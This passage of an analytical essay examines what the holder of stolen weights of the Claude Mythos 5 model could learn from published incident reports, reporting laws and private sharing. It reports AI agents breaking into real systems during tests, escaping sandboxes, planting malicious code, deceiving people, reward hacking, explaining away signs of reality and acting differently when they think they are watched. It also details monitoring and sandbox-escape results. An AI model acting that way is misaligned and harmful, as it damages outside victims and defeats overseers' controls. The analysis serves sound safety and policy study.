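Rebuilding other people's incidents as tests takes more work, but Anthropic has shown it can be done. It built one test whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, others that a model could not finish without probing the limits of its environment, and another modelled on part of OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face. Anthropic ran these on several of its models, and the newer ones behaved better than Mythos 5 but did not behave well every time. A group with stolen weights could run similar tests on the exact model it was using to learn whether a failure reported in one company's model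 also occurs in its own.

In the rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply about how the models would behave on a real network. Anyone else who rebuilt the incident would face the same uncertainty.

### What it could not get by reading

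An operator's logs record what its agent sent and received, while the victim knows which systems the agent reached, what else happened there and whether anything the agent left is still in place. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials and found that they were investigating the same event. A secret operator could read about that comparison afterwards but could not make one itself, because asking a victim whether the credentials were theirs would reveal that it had them.

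Hugging Face later published a detailed account of its side, to which OpenAI contributed. It ran to 23 pages when a reporter for Fortune (2026) printed it. A secret operator can learn a lot about that intrusion from the account, but nothing about the victims of its own agents. Those victims lose more from the operator's silence than the operator does. AISI worked with GitHub, the code-hosting platform, to remove what its agents had left behind and to warn the users they had contacted. When a secret operator's agent leaves malicious code in a public project, nobody tells the maintainers where to look.

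A secret operator would also miss private warnings. Irregular told the developers concerned about the incidents in late July, so Google had about seven weeks to act on those involving Gemini before the public heard of them. Irregular would not have warned someone with stolen Gemini weights, who might have learned nothing if a newspaper hadn't uncovered the incidents.

Public accounts of why the models had internet access during the tests don't quite agree. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that the access had been available by accident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the access was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on how to run them. If a setting was wrong, it needs correcting, but if the two sides misunderstood each other, they need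 a clearer agreement. An investigator could ask each of them what happened, but someone relying on the public reports can't resolve the disagreement.

Three of the organisations called in investigators. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and asked the independent AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research to study how its models had behaved. AISI said it intended to work with METR too. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend.

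This arrangement was useful before METR had reported anything. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, including those of the fourth incident. A secret operator has no outsider to prepare files for. It can read what METR and Redwood published about OpenAI's models, and perhaps recognise some of the behaviour, but it cannot have them examine its own logs.

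Disclosure also brings outside scrutiny. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's containment of models, its detection of unusual activity and its rules for reducing safeguards during tests. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Such scrutiny gives a company a reason to keep quiet next time, but it also makes the company answer questions that its own staff may not have asked.

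### How Anthropic corrected its first account

In its July 30 post, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act. On this reading, people had left a connection open, and Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The evidence was that Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

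Anthropic withdrew this in a later assessment. It concluded that the models were misaligned, meaning that they behaved in ways their developer did not want. It described biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

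Much of the new evidence came from replaying the incidents. Anthropic's researchers restarted a model at a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. Signs that the targets were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but had little effect on what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that it didn't attack only because it thought nothing was real. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

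The replays also weakened the most reassuring part of the July post. The newest of the three models had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, which Anthropic cited as a reason for cautious optimism. When the researchers replayed that run, the model usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 was more encouraging. It had recognised that the target was a real company and assumed it was permitted to attack it, but it proceeded significantly less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

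Someone who accepted the first account would close the internet connection and consider the problem solved, while someone who accepted the second would also expect the model to explain away warnings in other settings, including ones where it needs internet access to do its work. A secret operator who read only the July post would have fixed only the smaller problem. It could have corrected this mistake just by following the story for longer.

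A secret operator would get no such help with failures that only it had seen. It could replay its own incidents, since it has the weights. Anthropic revised its account using its own staff and methods, without waiting for METR, so the correction did not strictly require publication. But Anthropic had published its first explanation, so other researchers could challenge it, and had agreed to open its files to people who might reach a different conclusion. A group working in secret has no outsiders to disagree with it. It also has a motive to blame the setup, which it can change in a day, rather than the model, since it cannot request a replacement.

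Anthropic also searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found no single cause, though additional alignment training seemed to reduce the problem. A thief with only the weights could not do this search, because it requires training records.

### If OpenAI had kept quiet

The table gives a rough judgement of which later discoveries would still have happened if OpenAI had connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20 and told nobody.

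| Discovery | What prompted it | Without OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own detection | The same |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | OpenAI's announcement | Later, or perhaps never |
| Incidents in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models | Apparently Anthropic's message to Irregular | Probably later |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Gathering transcripts for METR | Later, or perhaps never |
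| AISI's incident | An alarm on AISI's own network | The same |
| OpenAI's agents on Wikimedia's sites | Outsiders' findings on other wikis | Probably later |

The case is strongest for Anthropic's first three incidents. Anthropic says it began searching because of OpenAI's disclosure. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known the connection was open, and the two victims it reached had noticed nothing, so no complaint was coming. The earliest incident had already gone unnoticed for about three months.

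Hugging Face's report came out five days before OpenAI's, but Anthropic does not mention it as a reason for the search. Because the gap was so short, this is only weak evidence that the report would never have led to a search. But Hugging Face described an attack by unknown persons and advised its users to replace their access tokens, so other developers had no clear reason to ask whether their own tests had attacked someone until OpenAI's announcement.

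Anthropic's search then seems to have led Irregular to alert other developers. Anthropic told the firm on July 27, and Irregular contacted the others in late July. If Anthropic's message prompted Irregular's, then OpenAI's announcement brought to light break-ins at eight organisations within about ten days: three by Claude, three by Gemini, and one each by models from OpenAI and Meta. The order of events supports this, but Irregular might instead have checked its tests after reading about Hugging Face.

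Even if OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic would presumably have heard from AISI, which discovered on July 28 that Claude Mythos 5 had been targeting real people. Anthropic might then have searched its own tests a week or two later than it did. But it might not have searched them at all, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, which gave Anthropic less reason to suspect tests that were supposed to be sealed. Silence from OpenAI could therefore have led to anything from a short delay to several undiscovered break-ins.

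OpenAI might also have been unable to keep the secret. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, hired forensic specialists and gone to law enforcement. A secret operator that rented anonymous machines would leave investigators much less evidence. In that case, the intrusion would have stayed on record as the work of an unknown model, with Hugging Face's two wrong guesses as the best available explanations. People assessing GPT-5.6 Sol would not have known about one of its most serious failures, and people assessing open-weight models might have counted the intrusion against those models.

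Google's silence was a real but milder case of this kind. By the time the public heard about Gemini, three other developers had already described the same faulty tests, so other companies had missed little practical advice. According to Google, Gemini stopped in all three cases after finding that it had reached a real company, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 had carried on. For seven weeks, anyone comparing the two models from public reports would have lacked this evidence in Gemini's favour, which shows that silence can make a model look worse as well as better.

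A company that discloses one incident may still leave others out. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems two months before they broke into Hugging Face, and the public learned of the earlier attack from outside researchers in September. Those researchers knew whose agents to look for, which they would not have known if the operator had been secret.

OpenAI had plenty of information before the Hugging Face intrusion, but information helps only if somebody acts on it. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating with others through an unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the hacking test, and the staff on call decided it could continue. On July 5, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The people leading that response did not know how significant the agents' communication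 was, although colleagues had noticed it weeks earlier. OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, and four days later its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

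## What published reports on Claude Mythos 5 would tell the holder of a stolen copy

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, suits a thought experiment about stolen weights because the company has published so much about the model's failures. As far as the public knows, nobody has stolen it. It is a different model from Claude Mythos Preview, which members of a private forum used without permission in April. Suppose a group copied the weights of Mythos 5 in June, has run them on its own machines ever since, and reads everything published about the model.

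Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is open to the general public and has classifiers that block hacking, while Mythos 5 runs without those classifiers for approved partners. Because the two share weights, the group can also learn something about its copy from published failures of Fable 5.

### The failures on record

A thief who read only the launch documents would have found little to worry about. Anthropic judged the level of misaligned behaviour to be low and similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report that accompanies a release, rated the alignment risk "very low". After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Mythos 5.1, raised the rating to "low".

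There had been milder warnings. In a business simulation, Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and justified it, though it had earlier called the practice unethical. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which an AI auditor simulates the internet around the model. It published the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where it also withdrew its first explanation of the incidents. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. In a second set of tests, the models worked on ordinary coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking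 out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a third test, which Anthropic now runs on new models before deployment. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something useful outside it. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) says the test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's products. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures from what appears to be the same test. Its figure for Mythos 5 is higher than 杨's, probably because 杨's covers only cases in which the model had no reasonable grounds to think it was authorised.

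| Test | What counted | Mythos 5 | Later Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt hacking exercise | A severely harmful action | 82% | Opus 5: 31%; Mythos 5.1: 33% |
| Coding tasks in a sandbox | An attempt to get out | 59% | Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |
| Weakened sandbox | Use of credentials or files from outside | 39% | Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Weakened sandbox | Such use without reasonable authorisation | 25.8% | Mythos 5.1: 12.7%; Mythos 5.2: 0.6–1.6% |
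| Simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face | An attack on the simulated company | 0% | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: 0% |

The first row is the best evidence of a model-specific failure. Opus 4.8, the model that Mythos 5 was supposed to resemble, had the next highest rate at 39%, less than half that of Mythos 5. Attempts to get out of a sandbox were more widespread. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, made them in 70% of runs, so the group would be wrong to treat them as peculiar to its copy.

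Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates. The auditor in the hacking exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably makes the rates higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often ordinary users create similar conditions.

### Which findings apply to the copy

A language model's weights determine how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Identical copies given the same text and settings will therefore tend to behave alike, whoever owns the computers. If Mythos 5 tends to explain away evidence that its targets are real, the stolen copy does too.

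The group could check this using Anthropic's published transcript of the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The group could load the transcript up to the 67th action, where the model was about to commit to the upload, and see what its own copy does next.

The percentages apply less well to a stolen copy, because they depend on the situation as well as the weights. Mythos 5's rates in the table range from 0% to 82%. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and 40% after three turns.

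So the group's failure rate would depend partly on how often its software repeats the rules. It might also depend on how the software condenses long conversations, the step Summer Yue blamed when an agent mishandled her inbox. Anthropic's researchers paused the PyPI transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Before the software condensed the conversation for the second time, the model almost never acknowledged that they might. Just afterwards, it did so about 40% of the time. Different software would condense a stolen copy's conversations at different points.

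The group could reasonably conclude that its copy is dangerous when a task has no permitted solution and the boundaries are vague, but it could not infer from the 82% figure how often its own agents would do severe harm in such tasks.

### What further training does to the findings

Fine-tuning a stolen copy, which means training it further on new examples or tasks, changes its weights and so makes the reports a less reliable guide to its behaviour. An Anthropic experiment shows how much behaviour can change. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If a task has a flaw, the model can learn reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the work.

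Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 flawed environments from Anthropic's real training. In each one, either models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. When tested in simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with the program that calculated its reward, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree in the same hacking simulations.

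The later assessment tested what seems to be the same model, a variant of Opus 4.8. In the simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, the variant attacked in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from roughly 26% to 52%. None of the eight production models in the comparison, including the ordinary Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, attacked. The researchers deliberately made the break-in easy, so the result reflects the variant's willingness to attack rather than its skill.

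Training can also make a model's reasoning less biased. Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, using 12 scenarios with five runs each. Opus 5's average score improved from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to about 1.7 late in it.

Anthropic did not run the 80-environment experiment on Mythos 5, so applying its findings to a stolen copy is an inference. But a group that fine-tuned its copy on home-made hacking or coding tasks would have good reason to distrust the table's most reassuring result, the 0% for the attack on Hugging Face. Opus 4.8 also scored 0%, but further training on flawed tasks raised that rate. Until the group tested the new version itself, it could more safely rely on the unfavourable findings.

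### Remedies the group could and could not copy

Anthropic has dealt with the faults of Mythos 5 partly by releasing new models and partly by adding external safeguards. Customers get both, but the holder of an old copy has to look for measures it can rebuild from a description.

| Remedy | Result in Anthropic's tests | Could the group copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sandbox and its limits, and tell the agent to stop and report when it lacks permission | Models tried to reach outside 68–96% less often | Yes |
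| Repeat the limits during the task | Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if it had just read them | Yes |
| Hide the agent's reasoning from the model that monitors it | In the PyPI incident, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50% | Yes, if it has a suitable monitor |
| Check each action before it runs | Anthropic's checker would have denied 66% of the actions in the PyPI incident | The method, but not Anthropic's checker |
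| Block hacking requests with trained classifiers | Fable 5's classifiers would have stopped the first three incidents | Only by training its own |
| Replace the model | Severely harmful actions fell from 82% to 33% with Mythos 5.1 | No |

The easiest remedies are changes to the wording of instructions. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second is a claim about the environment, and if it turns out to be false, the model may start to doubt whether anything else it sees is real. A group that read this advice could change its instructions the same day.

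Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor is less obvious. It keeps the monitor from reading arguments like the one about a simulation that persuaded it in the PyPI incident. The group could do the same, even with its stolen model as the monitor, but it would have to find out for itself how well that worked.

These measures could make a large difference to an old model. 杨 reports that Anthropic combined three of them: better instructions, a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, and auto mode, which screens actions before they run. Together they reduced Mythos 5's misaligned use of outside resources from 25.8% to 0.1%, lower than the rate for its successor, Mythos 5.2, without them. The group could copy the first two measures but would have to build its own version of auto mode. The result covers only sandbox escapes, and Anthropic warns that these rates are not estimates of real-world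 risk and that the measures do not replace a properly configured sandbox.

A group that stole the model for hacking would leave out some safeguards even if it had them. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, react to instructions that describe an attack, and the group would want to give its agents those instructions. Anthropic can make up for some of what it blocks with its other models. Pogorelec explains that when Fable 5.2 refuses a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

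The holder of a stolen copy would find Anthropic's repairs to its training even harder to use. The company stopped all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month in the spring of 2026, flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, and put those back only after fixing them. Knowing that bad environments are dangerous helps when training a new model, but it does not repair a finished one. The holder would also have no complete method to copy. According to 杨, Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models do better in Siren, though it suspects that training on respecting boundaries helped.

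Some advice may never reach the public. At the end of August, Anthropic was preparing separate safety practices for the partners who use Mythos 5 without the hacking classifiers. It promised to share more, but the group holding the stolen copy would see only what the company chose to publish.

The group might be missing somewhat less than the table suggests, because newer models are better at noticing tests. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic does not estimate how this changes the model's behaviour. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models behaving well because they think they are being tested. However, these percentages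 come from a different audit and do not show whether the sandbox results have the same problem.

### When the developer moves on to newer versions

Mythos 5 was the newest model of its line for 12 weeks, until Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos 5.2 and 5.1 among the models that security teams can apply for, but not Mythos 5. The omission suggests that few new customers will use Mythos 5, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic has retired it.

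So far, reports have continued anyway. The assessment of the first incidents appeared on September 9. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on October 23, together with an independent report from AISI. The Siren results, which compared Mythos 5 with other models, followed on November 24. A thief who copied the weights in June would still have been getting new information about them more than five months later.

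Much of this happened because Mythos 5 had been involved in serious incidents that Anthropic wanted to explain. An older model may get less attention. Anthropic studied the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 in less depth than the others. It said this was because it had found the incident more recently and had trained the older model on a significantly different mix of environments. It preferred to study how its newest models would have behaved. That is sensible for a company whose customers are moving to those models, but someone still running the old one would learn less about it.

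Developers do keep testing old models as a baseline. Anthropic's study of biased reasoning goes back to the Claude 4 series. But these tests look for failures that someone has already noticed, usually in a newer model. Users find other failures by accident, but only while they are still using the model, so these discoveries stop once the last declared operator has switched to a successor. The group with the stolen copy might then be the only one still running the model, and it would not report any failures it found.

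Someone holding a stolen copy of Mythos 5 would make a serious mistake by relying on reports about its successor. In the weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2's rate was 3.1%, less than a twelfth of Mythos 5's. Risk assessors could make a related mistake if they stopped counting a version when its developer withdrew it, because withdrawal ends customers' access but doesn't delete stolen copies.

### A group that tests and retrains the model itself

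A capable group might not need much help from Anthropic, since it can run replays and other tests on its own copy. Anthropic has released Petri, a version of its auditing software, although its internal version can do more. A state body with its own AI laboratory could also retrain the model. Opus 5's improvement during training shows that good environments can greatly reduce biased reasoning.

Testing is the easier part, but it works best for failures that the group already knows to look for. Anthropic had the weights, the training records and a team of specialists, and its pre-release tests still missed the behaviour of Mythos 5. Anthropic has since published the missing test, so the group can copy it. For the next unexpected failure, the group would have to think of the right test beforehand or wait until the failure happened.

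A small group could wait a long time to see a break-in. At the rate in Anthropic's first search, about one in 23,500 runs, a group with 1,000 runs would have only about a 4% chance of seeing even one. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's runs covered several models and many kinds of task. A group that used the model only for hacking might see a break-in much sooner, but it would still have to recognise it in the logs.

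Retraining is harder, and it can make the model worse. Even at Anthropic, training environments arrived faster than the review systems could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking, and resumed from earlier weights. A secret operator could do the same only if it noticed the signs, had kept earlier weights and could spare the computing time. With fewer staff and no outside reviewers, it could easily end up with a model closer to the one trained on 80 flawed environments than to Opus 5.

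A well-funded state laboratory might manage it. Its model would then no longer be Mythos 5, and Anthropic's reports would describe it less accurately with every round of training. Any new failures would exist only in the laboratory's version, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could find them by testing the original.

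## Incident reports and details that are kept from the public

Anthropic has published a great deal about Mythos 5, but it shares some details only with partners, investigators or governments. AI companies are also legally required to report certain incidents to officials, who keep the reports confidential. Secret operators can't read this confidential information, and neither can most people who run the same models openly.

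### What companies must report to governments

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's RAISE Act resembles it, and the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants (Article 73), and for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55).

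| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Whoever trained the frontier model | Whoever trained the frontier model | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Without undue delay |
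| Who receives it | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National authorities | The EU's AI Office |
| What the public gets | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Nothing guaranteed | Nothing guaranteed |
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Probably December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |

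An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, made the dates for Article 73 uncertain. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting duty presumably begins on the same dates. The duties on general-purpose models were already in force.

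The American laws cover very few events. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and Sidhu and colleagues quote the same four from California's law:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means that a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways.
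3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader because it covers serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, but it also excludes near misses.

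California officials said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). So everything the public learned from those companies that summer came from voluntary disclosures, leaks or outside researchers. Legislators had earlier narrowed some reporting categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

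OpenAI has since asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thinks the change could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

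Even a stricter law would not necessarily tell the public more. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California legislators may receive copies with trade secrets blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025). The yearly summaries must be anonymised and aggregated, and must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymising them will be hard, because the laws cover only a handful of developers. If a summary mentioned a model that had published malicious software in a code library, anyone who had followed the news would think of Anthropic. To keep the company anonymous, officials would have to remove the details that other operators could use.

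The reports may not contain much. California's reporting rules, as reproduced by the legal library Counsel Stack, require the official form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York's list is the same. Neither state requires the model's version, instructions or logs, which an investigator would need to find the cause. Officials can ask for more, but a secret operator that obtained a minimal report would learn less from it than from Anthropic's blog.

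### How these laws treat a stolen copy

In both states the duty to report belongs to whoever trained the model, so a thief who only runs a copy has no such duty. One clause of the RAISE Act lets New York act against "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the Act requires these statements only from large developers, so a court would have to decide whether the clause applies to anyone else. The Act's definition of a person also leaves out governments.

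Suppose a secret operator runs an agent on stolen weights, and the agent corrupts a clinic's booking system. A patient misses urgent treatment and suffers a lasting injury. In New York this could be a critical safety incident of the first kind, because the theft of weights led to bodily injury. The original developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. But first the developer would need to know that someone had its weights, that an AI agent had damaged the bookings, and that the agent was running on those weights. The clinic could report the incident through a channel that both states must open to the public, but only if it suspected that AI was involved.

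The EU comes closer to covering the theft itself. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. From an early report, officials would learn that an unknown operator might exist, though not what the thief's agents later did. They could then consider that possibility when unidentified AI systems later failed. Outsiders would still not know, since the AI Act does not require anyone to pool or publish the reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, so an army that ran a stolen model for those purposes would have no duties under it.

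### What companies tell one another

Companies can privately exchange details that they would not want to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

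An accident, such as the freight company's agent deleting live orders because it misread an instruction, belongs on this list only if it reveals a worrying ability or a flaw that someone could exploit. The freight company also isn't a member, so it would depend on its supplier to pass on anything useful.

Events in the summer of 2026 give some evidence of how well private sharing worked. OpenAI and Anthropic were both members, yet Anthropic began searching its tests only after OpenAI's public announcement. This suggests that Anthropic had received no earlier private warning, or none that led it to search. OpenAI had known of its part in the Hugging Face attack for only a day before the announcement, so it could not have warned Anthropic of that attack much sooner. But OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems in May, and if OpenAI had recognised what had happened, it could have warned Anthropic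 weeks before the announcement.

Irregular's warnings to developers in late July are a better example of private sharing because they described a specific problem to the companies that could act on it.

Private sharing keeps both kinds of message from secret operators, but also from small developers, universities and people who run open-weight models. A wider scheme could let these groups apply to join, and its organisers could check who they are. More information would leak, though, because a secret operator could try to join under a false identity.

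### Details withheld from hostile readers

Companies also leave details out of what they publish. Anthropic has released only parts of the transcripts from its summer incidents. Someone with a stolen copy of Mythos 5 can already replay the PyPI incident, and complete transcripts would let them replay the others too.

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld far more in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026. They announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret, but they said the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected.

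This is a discovery about other people's systems rather than a failure of a model, but it shows when withholding works well. A bank that reads the statement knows to move to the newer standards sooner and doesn't need the method to do so, whereas an attacker does need it. But a secret operator can still learn from the statement that a strong enough model can find such a weakness, and may decide to spend computing time looking for one.

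Honest and hostile readers often need the same details about a model failure. If the freight company published the instruction, the agent's permissions and the command that those permissions failed to block, every firm with the same model could test for the same mistake, and so could a secret operator. If 500 firms and one secret operator run the model, cutting those details from the report would withhold them from 500 firms to stop one operator from seeing them. That could be right if the operator might use them to do enormous damage, but the details of a mistake that deletes old files give an attacker very little help.

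How a hostile reader would use the information also matters. Instructions for breaking into a particular server help an attacker and the server's owner, so the developer can send them to the owner privately. A description of when a model ignores its limits helps anyone who wants to test a copy of the model, but also anyone who wants to provoke the behaviour.

Keeping a remedy from thieves can leave everyone else less safe. If Anthropic had sent its advice on how to forbid internet access only to customers, a secret operator might have kept giving its agents the worse instruction, and those agents would have been more likely to break into a stranger's system. The advice also makes a stolen model more dependable, which helps a thief who wants to use it for crime. But a group that intends to attack people can already choose its targets without the advice, while strangers' servers are somewhat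 safer when agents stay within their limits. For most safety instructions, publishing therefore seems better than withholding.

When a company discloses few details about an incident, its mistakes are also harder to correct. Anthropic revised its first explanation of the summer's incidents itself, but outsiders with only a summary could not have shown that the explanation was wrong. A company can reduce this problem by giving full records to a few investigators, as Anthropic agreed to do with METR. The public then has to rely on the investigators' judgement, but someone outside the company has seen the evidence.

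### Anonymous reports

A secret operator might still try to report a failure without giving its name. The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous submissions, but its editors work from published accounts, so the operator would have to publish an account under a false name and then submit a link.

The details of the failure are a greater danger than the website's records or the writing style, though those might also help someone trace the sender. The danger depends on how many people can use the model. Thousands of customers could have written an anonymous report about Fable 5, so it would not reveal that a stolen copy exists. Mythos 5 has the same weights but is available only to approved partners. Very few of them could have sent a report of a hacking failure that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked.

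The database's definition of an incident includes alleged harm, so its editors could record an unproven story, but they couldn't tell it from one invented by a prankster or a competitor. The original developer has the same weights and could try to reproduce the failure. This would work for a mistake the model makes often. It would probably not work for a break-in that happens once in more than 20,000 runs unless the report included a transcript from which to restart the model, and a real transcript would contain names, addresses and tasks that could identify the sender.

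A careful operator could get around part of this problem by reproducing the failure with an invented task. If the failure also occurred on the public model, the operator could report it as an ordinary customer, and the developer could confirm it without trusting the sender. Secret operators may therefore be able to report a flaw in the model, but they cannot safely report the incident in which they found it. The developer could fix the flaw in its next version without learning who had been harmed, how many runs the group had made, or even that the group existed.

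The operator would also have little reason to file such a report. It would not receive the corrected model, so it would benefit only if the developer published a fix that it could copy. The report would also draw attention to a weakness that the operator might prefer to exploit. No such report is publicly known, though a successful one would look like any other bug report.

The official channels offer a secret operator less protection than the word "confidential" suggests. Cal OES, the Californian office that receives the reports, invites both developers and members of the public to submit them confidentially on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Confidentiality keeps a report from the public, but a secret operator worries mainly about the authorities, and the office or the attorney general may pass reports on to state agencies and the federal government.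 The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so an unsigned account of a stolen model might get no attention.

The public channel could be more useful to someone inside the group who wanted to expose it. With no need to protect the operation, that person could hand over logs and say where the model was running. But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees of frontier developers, and legislators removed contractors before passing the law. A technician who worked for a thief would have to rely on whatever protection prosecutors offered.

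### Why aviation's system would not cover a thief

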